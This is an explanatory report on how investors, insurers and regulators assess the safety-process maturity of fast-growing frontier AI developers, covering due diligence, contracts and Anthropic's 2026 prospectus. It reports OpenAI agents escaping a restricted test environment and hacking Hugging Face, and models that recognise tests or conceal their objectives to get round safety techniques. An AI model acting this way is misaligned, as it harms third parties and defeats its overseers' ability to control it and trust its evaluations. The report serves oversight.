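# How investors and outside parties assess safety-process maturity at fast-growing AI developers

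## What is safety-process maturity, and why do outsiders need to judge it?

Safety-process maturity is how reliably an AI developer does its safety work. A company's safety process is the set of repeatable steps it uses to find, measure and reduce risks from its AI systems and to decide which risks to accept. The process is mature to the extent that the company has defined those steps, staff follow them under pressure, other people check them, and the company corrects them after a failure. Maturity matters most at frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the most capable level. Some of them have grown very quickly, and investors, insurers, customers and regulators must judge their safety work while seeing little of it.

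The steps follow a pattern long used in older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages. A developer plans, including how much risk it will accept; identifies what could go wrong; analyses how likely and how severe each outcome would be; evaluates the result against the limits it set; and mitigates until the risk falls within them. The paper also finds that emerging practice at frontier developers often departs from established standards. Sometimes this is because the science is unsettled, sometimes because AI practice conflicts with the older standards, and sometimes because companies fall short even where everyone seems to agree on what to do. Failure to carry out agreed practice clearly counts against a company's maturity, but the lack of a test that nobody has invented counts against it only if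 the company writes as if it had one.

### Model, record and process

Outsiders tend to run together a safe model, a safe record and a reliable process.

Testing a model gives some evidence of whether it is safe, but only for that model in that configuration, and developers change both often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about a whole company drawn from one part of it. A model that passes every test can still do harm if someone steals it, and a model the company never releases can do harm inside the company.

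A short record without serious failures is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because such failures are rare even at careless developers. In an invented example, a careless developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure with each release, and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. After ten releases, the careless developer will still have a clean record about 60 percent of the time, and the careful one about 90 percent. The record also covers only past models, which are less capable than the next one.

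A developer's safety process carries over from one model to the next. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Investors in such a company are paying mostly for models that do not exist yet, and they can learn little about those by testing today's models. Even a reliable process does not guarantee a good outcome, since careful companies sometimes release flawed models and careless ones can avoid problems for years by luck.

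### Two ladders

The practice of grading an organisation's process in levels comes from software. The US government wanted a way to tell which contractors could deliver working software, so the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University produced a questionnaire in 1987 and later a full model. The best-known edition is *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993). At the *initial* level, work is ad hoc and success depends on talented individuals. At the *repeatable* level, an organisation can do again what worked on a similar project. At the *defined* level, the whole organisation shares one written process. At the *managed* level, it measures that process in numbers, and at the *optimizing* level, it uses those numbers to keep improving the process. *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*, an overview by Paulk, Curtis and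 colleagues, credits more than six years of experience with process improvement and comments from hundreds of reviewers, so the levels are based on practitioners' judgement rather than experimental results.

Safety researchers have their own ladder. The psychologist Patrick Hudson expanded the sociologist Ron Westrum's three types of culture (pathological, bureaucratic and generative) to five, as Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* briefly recounts. Hudson's levels describe attitudes. People in a *pathological* organisation care about not getting caught. A *reactive* organisation does a great deal after every accident. A *calculative* one has systems for managing all its hazards, and a *proactive* one looks for the problems those systems miss. In a *generative* one, people work safely as a matter of course.

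The difference is easier to see in a single control, which is a measure a company uses to prevent or detect a failure. The table shows how one control, the sign-off a developer requires before it releases a model, might look at each level of both ladders.

| Level | What the release sign-off looks like |
|---|---|
| **Software process** | |
| Initial | Whoever is in charge that week decides, and leaves no record. |
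| Repeatable | The team reuses the checklist from its last release. Another team has a different checklist, or none. |
| Defined | One written procedure covers every release and names who signs, on what evidence, and who can refuse. |
| Managed | The company counts waived tests, late sign-offs and problems that surface after approval. |
| Optimizing | When problems keep slipping past a test, the company replaces the test and checks that the new one catches more. |
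| **Safety culture** | |
| Pathological | Staff sign so that a signature is on file if a regulator asks. |
| Reactive | Sign-off turns strict after an incident and slackens as memories fade. |
| Calculative | The form is always complete. Nobody asks whether it lists the right hazards. |
| Proactive | The signer looks for hazards missing from the form and holds the release to study them. |
| Generative | A junior engineer can stop a release and expects managers to back the decision. |

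A developer can rank high on one ladder and low on the other. Hudson argues in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* that even a thorough management system is not enough to sustain safe performance unless the culture supports it. In a video for Safe Work Australia, he calls the calculative organisation "still inherently reactive" because it collects a lot of data and then waits. A developer with extensive policies and complete forms may still be at this calculative stage.

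The upper levels of the software ladder also apply less well to severe AI risk. Software teams find bugs often enough to count them, but catastrophes are too rare for that. A developer that wants to manage by numbers therefore has to measure lesser events, such as near misses and waived tests, and hope that they correlate with the risk of catastrophe.

### The documents outsiders meet

Most outsiders start with what the company has published. The broadest of these documents is the safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The frameworks usually center on capability thresholds. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry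 if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development.

All twelve frameworks cover deployment safeguards, accountability, and how the company will update the policy. Fewer include commitments that could be more burdensome. As of December 2025, nine companies set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed to capability elicitation, which is testing designed to bring out everything a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made part of this voluntary practice mandatory by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish, implement, and comply with a framework.

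A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it knows of and the safeguards it applied. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often cite outside benchmarks and findings as well. A risk report is periodic and covers the whole company. In it the developer argues how large the risks from all its models are, including any in internal use, and a good report gives reasons that a sceptic could challenge. A simple check on process is whether the system card includes the tests promised in the framework.

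In all of these documents, the company is describing itself. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, argue that understanding a safety culture requires knowing what an organisation does as well as what it says, and published documents are much better evidence of what it says than of what it does. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information on AI rarely gives the exact conditions of a test and doesn't let a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

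### Why rapid growth strains a process

In a company of a few hundred people, whoever approves a release probably knows who ran the tests and how far to trust them. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* counted 300 employees at Anthropic, up from 85 at the start of that year. By 30 September 2026 the company had about 5,300, according to its share-offering prospectus as cited in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most of those people were not there when the early habits formed, so practices that used to pass by word of mouth now have to be written down and taught. Informal arrangements also tend to depend on one or two people. Flight Safety Australia observes that, in organisations generally, when a safety champion leaves there is often nobody to keep pressing for safety.

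Revenue creates a different kind of pressure. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month, against $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Existing models continue to sell when a release is delayed, but another month of safety work is still expensive where most revenue comes from recent models. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams are pressed to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

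Fast growth also increases the amount of work to check. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Claude models wrote 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if a control requires a person to read every change, the company cannot hire enough reviewers to keep up with a 45-fold increase. It can have a model review some of the changes, but the process then depends partly on the trustworthiness of the kind of system it is meant to check.

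As capabilities change, safeguards that suit one model may not suit its successor. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's use of AI to speed up its own research may cause capabilities to advance faster than the matching safety work.

Growth does not have to weaken safety processes, because it pays for specialists, better security and more testing, and a large company can afford to wait. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This is some evidence that a fast-growing developer can hold back, although it comes from the company itself. The growth figures are all Anthropic's because few rivals have published anything comparable. OpenAI may not list its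 shares until 2027, and Google and Meta report their AI work within the accounts of much larger businesses.

### Who judges, and what they cannot see

Private investors commit money before a company lists and may be unable to sell for years. The investment manager Baillie Gifford put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic on those terms, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In return, private investors can often ask questions that the public cannot. Public shareholders can sell at any time but depend on what the company files, and they may have little say in how it is run. Insurers have to pay for covered failures. Enterprise customers build their own products on a developer's model, so the model's failures become failures in their products. Brundage and colleagues also warn that standards of care are unsettled and that a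 court may later find a customer negligent for deploying the model at all.

Other outsiders judge safety-process maturity on someone else's behalf. Auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's claims. They risk their reputation on the result, and the developer sometimes pays their fee. Raters publish scores, based mostly on public material, that let outsiders compare companies. Regulators are accountable for harm to people who never bought anything from the developer.

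The tools these parties already have do not always help them judge safety-process maturity. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on a five-part scorecard that covers revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance optionality, moat durability and compute independence, but not safety process.

The outsiders all face information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows things that matter to them and that they cannot easily find out. For example, a developer knows how often its staff waived a test last year, but its insurer does not. Developers do not fully understand their own systems either, and disclosure cannot give outsiders knowledge that developers lack.

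Information asymmetry can lead to adverse selection, in which worse risks crowd out better ones. Suppose that five careful developers each cost an insurer $2 million a year in claims and five careless ones each cost $10 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge about $6 million. The careful developers find this too expensive and go without insurance, so the insurer is left collecting $6 million each from companies that cost it $10 million each. It must then raise the price or leave the market. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harm altogether, but Brundage and colleagues attribute this to risks that are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, so adverse selection is at most part of the reason.

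The same thing can happen without insurance. A careful developer pays for testing, security staff and delays. A less careful one can publish much the same claims without those expenses, and customers who cannot see the difference have no reason to pay more for it. More claims will not help the careful company. It needs evidence that is easy to produce with a sound process and hard to fake without one, such as dated records of the releases that its own staff delayed and what happened next.

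## What does an investor's due diligence on safety involve?

Due diligence is the investigation an investor makes before committing money. For a private company, it usually covers the accounts, contracts, technology and people. An investor can examine safety the same way, by identifying which risks matter, requesting documents, interviewing staff, testing controls and calling references before deciding whether to invest and on what terms. Investors have no accepted standard for this at a frontier developer, so they have to adapt general ones. ILPA's *Due Diligence Questionnaire 2.0* (2021), a standard form for questioning private fund managers, contains a long list of questions, with appendices for requested documents and references.

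Much of the money reaches private companies through such funds. The fund manager chooses the companies and does the due diligence. The asset owners behind the fund, such as pension schemes and endowments, mostly see what the manager shows them.

### From scope to decision

An investor starts by deciding which failures to investigate. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that invests only in AI, uses a risk register that scores each threat by likelihood and severity. Morris and Rosenberg's *Underwriting Responsible AI* says the scores should guide an investment committee's discussion but not dictate the result. That is sensible for frontier AI, because estimates of the likelihood of the worst outcomes are largely guesswork.

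An investor's safety review can easily leave out whole parts of a company. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension trustee, recounts in Institutional Investor how OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An investor who had looked only at how OpenAI releases products would have missed the activity that led to the attack. A sceptic would want the review to cover training, testing and internal use, and the investor to write down which risks it chose not to examine.

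The document request begins with the developer's published safety framework. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, mapped the contents of such a framework onto California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice. One component is a structured process for deciding whether to proceed. The investor can then ask for the records this process should produce, such as minutes of release decisions, lists of waived tests, incident logs and board papers. Working records that staff made before any investor asked are much better evidence than a summary prepared for investors, especially if some of the records embarrass the company.

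An investor should interview the people who run safety tests as well as executives, because executives have reason to present the safety policy well and the testers know how much time they actually got. Inc. Russia, citing a November 2026 Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources, reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some also think leaders underestimate the risks. An investor who met only the chief executive might not hear these concerns. The investor, not the company, should choose whom to interview, see them without their managers, and ask about events more than opinions. For example, the investor could ask when a test result last changed a release date, or what happened to the last test that nobody had time to finish. The answers are convincing when several people separately give the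 same details and the records match.

An investor tests a control by checking whether it worked in a sample of past cases. The investor has to choose the sample, since the company would offer its tidiest cases. A small sample can also miss failures. If staff skip a required check 10 percent of the time, a random sample of ten cases has about a 35 percent chance of including no skipped checks, and a sample of 25 has about a 7 percent chance. Most developers make so few major releases that an investor can examine all of them from the past year.

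A venture investor checking references would normally call customers and former colleagues. To check safety, the investor should call outside evaluators whom the developer has allowed to test its models. The investor should ask how many days they had, which version of the model they tested, what they requested and did not get, whether the company could stop them publishing, and what changed because of their work. Outsiders sometimes know things that a company has not mentioned. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers found further incidents involving OpenAI's agents and say that the company knew about them but kept quiet. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to be polite, so a sceptical investor would also want to speak to one who has stopped working with the developer. If a confidentiality agreement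 prevents that conversation, the investor can ask the company to waive it and should note any refusal.

Findings can change the price, the contract or the decision to invest. A lower price compensates the investor for a risk but doesn't reduce it, so it suits problems that would mainly cost the company money. Peony's *AI Due Diligence Checklist* (2026), a vendor's list of 90 checks for buyers of AI companies, marks each check according to whether a finding should end the deal, change the price or only confirm the company's general position. Deciding this in advance is useful because people who want a deal can explain away almost anything. Harris, in *Red Flags Are (Mostly) in the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that most of the glaring errors in scandals like Theranos and FTX are obvious only in hindsight. A sceptic would therefore look for a memo, written before the investigation began, listing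 the findings that would stop the investor from investing.

### Tracing one claim

Hexham AI, a hypothetical developer with 900 employees, wants to raise $2 billion. One investor decides to check the claim in the company's presentation to investors that "no model ships without safety approval".

Hexham's two-page written rule requires the head of safety to approve every "major model release" in writing, based on nine listed tests, but it doesn't define "major". Hexham made eleven releases in the past year, and its product team classed three of them as minor updates that needed no approval. One of those updates let the model run code unattended for hours, which may matter more for safety than anything in the major releases. The rule also doesn't cover models that only Hexham's staff use.

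The investor asks for the approvals of all eight major releases, and every one is signed. In six cases the head of safety signed before the release, with all nine test results attached. Another approval is dated the day after the release. Hexham calls this a clerical slip, and an email in which the head of safety approved the release two days beforehand supports this. The remaining approval, from June, came the night before launch, with two tests unfinished.

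The file contains no refusals. The head of safety might approve every request, or teams might fix problems before they ask for approval. The investor therefore looks for requests that she sent back, and finds one. In March she returned a model because it gave usable answers to questions about making a toxin. The team retrained it, which delayed the launch by three weeks. The test results, messages and revised launch plan all date from that month. This is the best evidence in Hexham's favour, because the delay cost money and nobody staged it for an investor.

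Hexham's chief executive can overrule the head of safety but must then tell the board in writing. The board's minutes record no such case. When the investor asks about June, the head of safety says that a rival had just announced a similar product, and that the chief executive phoned to tell her the launch would happen nine days earlier than planned. She signed off on the launch, so formally nobody overruled her. An engineer describes the same week in a separate interview, and an outside evaluator says that Hexham cut its testing time from ten days to three. The two missing tests finished a week after launch, and the model passed both.

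The sentence in the presentation is false for the three minor updates, and in June it was only formally true. Hexham's process works when there is time but fails when a rival launches, which is when an investor most needs it to work. The model eventually passed, but this does not change the assessment, because nobody knew it would pass when the head of safety signed. A reasonable investor might still go ahead if Hexham extended the rule to every release and to internal use, and required the board to approve any launch with unfinished tests. The investor could also hold back part of the money for six months and then check the new approvals.

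### Calvello's argument

Few investors seem to do anything this detailed. Calvello argues that asset owners neglect frontier AI risk even though they already know how to investigate risks they cannot observe directly. When they invest with a credit manager, they demand covenants, audited accounts and default triggers. When they invest in a quantitative fund, they examine the stress tests and how the model can be switched off. For cyber risk, they want evidence of controls, and liability if those controls fail. He thinks they do not examine frontier AI this way partly because the investment industry already has "responsible AI", which covers bias, privacy, explainability and jobs, but seldom the possibility that a system acts in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed.

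He wants asset owners to put several questions to private equity firms whose companies build frontier or near-frontier AI into their main products. Who outside the company can confirm that its controls work? How would the fund find out that one had failed, and how quickly? If the system harms a third party, who is responsible, and how much could the fund lose? Has the company given anyone clear power to stop a deployment, and has that person ever used it? He also asks whether the company draws on an existing preparedness framework, even one written by someone else.

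The question about using the authority to halt is probably the most revealing, because a good answer describes a specific event, including when it happened and what the company gave up. At Hexham, it would lead directly to the events of March. Calvello's comparison with credit is less helpful for pricing the risk. Lenders can estimate losses from long records of defaults, but nobody has such a record for catastrophic AI failures, so an investor can ask a lender's questions but can't calculate expected losses the same way. Calvello also suggests that failing to ask may breach fiduciary duty, the legal duty to manage other people's money prudently. He cites no ruling to support this, so it is better read as a warning than as settled law.

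Calvello gives no figures for his claim that almost no fund manager has to answer questions about safety, but a recent survey is consistent with it. Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investment, and its partners surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73 percent thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Yet ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that only 14 percent rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27 percent felt they had enough expertise in-house. UK Private Capital (2026) adds that fewer than half include responsible AI in due diligence. The organisers distributed the survey through networks for responsible and impact investing, so venture investors in general probably do less.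 The share who ask about loss of control is likely smaller still, since responsible AI is a broader and more familiar subject.

### What the checklists test

Investors who want to ask about safety can choose among several published lists. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* is a checklist for venture investors. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes another, which Reframe Venture and its partners released in December 2025. Railpen, a British pension manager responsible for more than £34 billion, published *Navigating AI* (2026). Thomas Abrams suggests first steps for members of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. Cambridge Associates' *2025 PI Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026) reports how private fund managers answered an operational questionnaire.

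| Source | Main subject | Closest it comes to severe AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| UT Ventures | Whether the product, margins and customers are real | Whether staff can reverse an agent's wrong action, and whether the company has tested for attacks that hijack it |
| Project Liberty Institute | Data, dependence on suppliers, user trust and compliance | Where hidden technical or governance problems may build up |
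| Railpen | How well listed companies govern AI and report on it | Errors that spread across firms using the same model |
| Abrams | Board oversight, regulation, human rights and environmental impact | How companies identify, monitor and escalate AI risks |
| Cambridge Associates | The fund manager's own use of AI | Oversight and data security at the fund manager |

The venture checklist mostly protects investors from being misled about the business. For a first call, UT Ventures suggests asking whether the company can give a live demonstration on inputs the investor supplies, what its gross margin on AI revenue is, and what its three biggest customers use the product for each day. A frontier developer could answer all three questions perfectly while its safety process was failing. The later questions are more useful, and some would apply directly to a safety review, such as what changed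 after the company's last security incident. But only one of the eleven red flags at the end, the lack of a way to reverse an agent's actions, comes with a warning of catastrophic failure.

The institutional lists cover governance in more depth. When Railpen applied its framework to its own listed shares, it found that many companies cite responsible AI principles but few show evidence of applying them. That is the right distinction for judging a safety process. Railpen's list of systemic risks is less suited to frontier developers, because its only example for companies that build foundation models is correlated errors among their customers. An investor working from that example would not think to ask about a model that helps with a biological weapon or breaks into another company's servers. Railpen does direct investors to safety benchmarks and databases of past incidents, where they might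 come across such cases.

Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) advises investors not to send its tool to founders as a form, because its purpose is to identify what to investigate further. Altiorem's *AI in your portfolio*, a summary of a briefing for endowments, describes the Reframe and Railpen tools as aids to continuing dialogue, not pass-or-fail tests. That suits a shareholder in a listed company, who can keep talking to it for years, but an investor about to commit money to a private company needs to treat some answers as reasons to stop the deal. Self-assessments give that investor even less to rely on. Santa Clara University's *Responsible AI Assessment & Benchmark for Venture Capital and AI Companies*, which is offered to venture-backed AI companies, leaves each company in control of who sees its results. This may encourage honest answers, but an investor will mostly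 see the results that companies are happy to share.

### What a contract can secure

An investor who goes ahead can ask for warranties in the contract, which are formal promises that certain facts about the company are true, with a remedy if they are not. *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, compares two influential sets of model warranties. The American set, from the National Venture Capital Association, concentrates on generative AI tools. The company promises that it uses them lawfully and within their licences, and that it has not used them in ways that could weaken its ownership of important intellectual property. The British set, from the British Venture Capital Association, covers all AI. It requires governance policies, records of where training data came from, and a promise that the company's AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm.

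No frontier developer could honestly make that last promise without exceptions. But the exceptions might be the most valuable part, since the company would have to write down the risks it knows about. Orrick observes that the British approach aims to inform investors as well as allocate losses.

Warranties describe a company on the day it gives them. An investor needs information rights, which entitle it to regular reports, to learn what happens later. These reports usually cover finances, but they could also cover waived tests and late approvals. An incident-notice clause requires the company to report defined events by a deadline. The definition has to include failures during testing, or it would miss events like the Hugging Face attack. A developer still cannot report what it has not detected. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes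 hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking part in that attack without anyone noticing at first.

A covenant is a continuing promise to do or not do something, such as Hexham's promise to launch with unfinished tests only if the board agrees. Calvello points out that investors have no standard covenant that triggers when a system does something its developer did not intend. A lender can often demand early repayment when a borrower breaks a covenant, but a shareholder usually can't, so a safety covenant needs some other consequence, such as holding back part of the investment.

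A board seat gives an investor the most access. A director receives the board's papers, can question the head of safety and votes on major decisions. But a director has only one vote and owes duties to the company as a whole, so cannot act simply as one investor's inspector. In its guidance for asset owners, PRI advises them to judge a venture fund's answers partly by its influence over companies, including whether it holds board seats.

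### Who has the leverage

The best-known developers have little reason to grant such terms. In an oversubscribed round, investors offer more money than the company wants to take, so it can replace a demanding investor with one who asks for less. The Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026) describes venture firms investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic, although they had traditionally avoided backing rival start-ups. Ethan Choi, a partner at Khosla Ventures, which has invested in OpenAI, said that some firms had "lowered the bar for conflicts". Investors who relax their own rules to get into a round are unlikely to risk their place by demanding test records.

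Backing two rival developers also weakens an investor's claim to information from either one. Each may reasonably fear that whatever it tells the investor will reach its rival, and detailed safety records can reveal an unreleased model's capabilities.

Contracts for these rounds are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how often investors ask for safety terms or get them. Some investors have bargaining power because few can supply a large part of the money sought. Anthropic, for example, was seeking more than $20 billion in early 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all discussed investing in both developers, but these companies also sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they profit from rapid growth as suppliers as well as investors.

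Asset owners may have more influence over ordinary venture funds. Reframe Venture reports that investors at its Stanford summit said asset owners have more power than they think, particularly while funds struggle to raise money. ImpactAlpha reports that about half of the venture investors in the 2025–26 survey expect responsible AI to come up when they next raise a fund. Pressure from asset owners can change what a fund manager asks a start-up, but it will have much less effect at a frontier developer where the manager holds a tiny stake and has no board seat.

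### When delay costs more than harm

Even an investor with leverage may not want to use it for safety. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion can delay a release by three months for more testing. The delay would cost the company $300 million and reduce the chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people by one percentage point, which prevents $500 million of damage on average. The delay is worth it for society. But shareholders can lose no more than the $10 billion their company is worth, so the delay saves them at most $100 million of expected loss. They are better off launching, and more so if the courts would not make the developer pay. An investor that only wants to protect its money can therefore do thorough, honest due diligence and still favour the launch.

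The drawbacks of delay are also easier to see. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' September 2026 pledges to slow development unsettled some of their start-up customers. Inc. Russia's account of the Axios investigation also mentions the risk of losing customers and a technical lead to competitors that keep releasing stronger models.

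Some investors, however, have reasons to favor caution. A large pension fund owns shares across the economy, so damage that one developer does to others may reduce the value of the fund's other holdings. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes a survey in which 75 percent of asset owners considered the harms that data and AI impose on others a significant long-term investment risk. A fund that owns shares in two rival developers also loses less when one of them delays and customers move to the other. But the asset owners with the broadest holdings often have the least direct contact with the developer, because they invest through fund managers whose pay usually depends on the gains from particular investments.

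Investors may also reward a reputation for caution. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) said the companies' warnings might appeal to investors ahead of their planned listings. If so, a developer can gain from sounding careful whether or not it is. Investors can check whether it is careful only by examining its records during due diligence.

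### Have investors refused?

It is hard to find a documented case of an investor declining to back a frontier developer on safety grounds, or of a developer refusing an investor's request for safety records. Such cases may go unreported, because negotiations are confidential and an investor that declines has little reason to announce it, especially if it may want to join a later round.

The examples on record are milder than a refusal to invest. Reframe Venture says that some large asset owners already require reporting on AI, and ImpactAlpha describes American asset owners asking fund managers directly how they manage AI risk. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* reports that more than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations have signed voluntary commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs,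 which include testing for product safety. WYSO reports that OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027 and cited safety, but that its chief executive presented this as the company's own decision rather than a response to investors who had refused to buy.

A fund that wanted credit for taking safety seriously could publish, without naming any company, how many developers it asked for release records, how many provided them, and how often the answers changed the terms or ended the deal.

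## What can a prospectus tell an investor about safety?

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts, management and risks. Ordinary buyers rely heavily on this document because, unlike private investors with enough leverage, they cannot interview the head of safety or ask for test records.

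The main example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before becoming the first major frontier developer to list in its own right. SEC staff review such filings and can ask for changes, but they don't test a developer's models. The cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, allowing the sale to go ahead.

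### Why companies write risk factors defensively

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out one that readers needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. An accounting firm must audit the accounts and can be held liable for them, but the law requires no equivalent check on what a developer writes about safety.

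Suppose a company sells 980 million shares at $83, as Anthropic did, and the price falls to $50 when a concealed safety failure comes out. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion, less whatever part of the fall the company can trace to other causes. Adding another paragraph of warnings costs almost nothing. Listed companies have some statutory protection for forecasts accompanied by meaningful cautions, but it does not cover an initial public offering (IPO), so a company going public has to rely on an older court doctrine, under which specific warnings can stop an optimistic statement from being misleading.

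The State of AI, an online publication, argues that discussing existential risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a prospectus puts management's view on record under legal liability. That liability is a good reason to take the filing more seriously than a blog post, but buyers mostly sue over risks that a company left out and hardly ever over risks that it exaggerated. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that management is worried. A reassuring factual claim deserves more weight, because the company could be held liable if it were false.

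The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker for people who buy after the offering. In a 2023 case about Slack, the Supreme Court confirmed that buyers who sue must trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge. Tracing them may be difficult for Anthropic's buyers, because the company let employees sell some of their shares on the first day, as Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) reports.

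### What Anthropic disclosed

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing is 335 pages long. Many of the 93 pages on risks cover chip supply, dependence on a few customers and a dispute with the Pentagon, but some contain admissions that are directly relevant to the company's safety process.

Wang and Soni, who reviewed a September draft for Reuters, quote Anthropic's statement that models' possible awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than in use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a related passage in the October version, where Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing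 their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. These limits matter to anyone who relies on system cards, whether from Anthropic or from any other developer whose models can recognise a test.

Anthropic warns that AI-assisted research may outpace its safety work and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor would want to know which measurement would show that this had happened and who would then stop the training.

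NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes more mundane admissions. Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and it can't guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Its safeguards may become outdated, or someone may disable them by accident. Accidentally disabling a safeguard would be a process failure, and preventing it requires no scientific advance.

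Wang and Soni report that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Investors can learn little about a full year from one week chosen by the company, and computing power leaves out salaries. A dollar figure would also be hard to interpret, because accounting rules do not define safety spending and two developers could count very different work. Such a figure would be most useful if the company kept one definition for several years, so that investors could see whether safety work grew as fast as the rest of the business.

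The prospectus is more informative about the pressures on the safety process. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, Khaleej Times reports. Many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on customer usage, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. These conditions make a long delay to a release expensive. But the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, thezvi notes, so it could afford to wait.

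### The SpaceX comparison

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. By Wang and Soni's count, risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, or 14 percent. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors, or 28 percent of the total. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic is twice as candid or twice as dangerous.

Neither conclusion follows. AI is Anthropic's whole business and only part of SpaceX's, and Anthropic's executives have said alarming things in public for years. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Lawyers would struggle to defend a prospectus that left this danger out, whatever they thought of it. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common in these filings. SEC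 rules try to discourage padding by requiring a short summary when the risk section exceeds 15 pages, but they don't limit its length.

The length of the risk-factor section is a poor measure of a company's safety process, as Anthropic's own drafts show. The September draft had roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261, so the section grew by about 13 pages in a month while its share of the document fell slightly. Neither shift is evidence that the company's safety process had changed.

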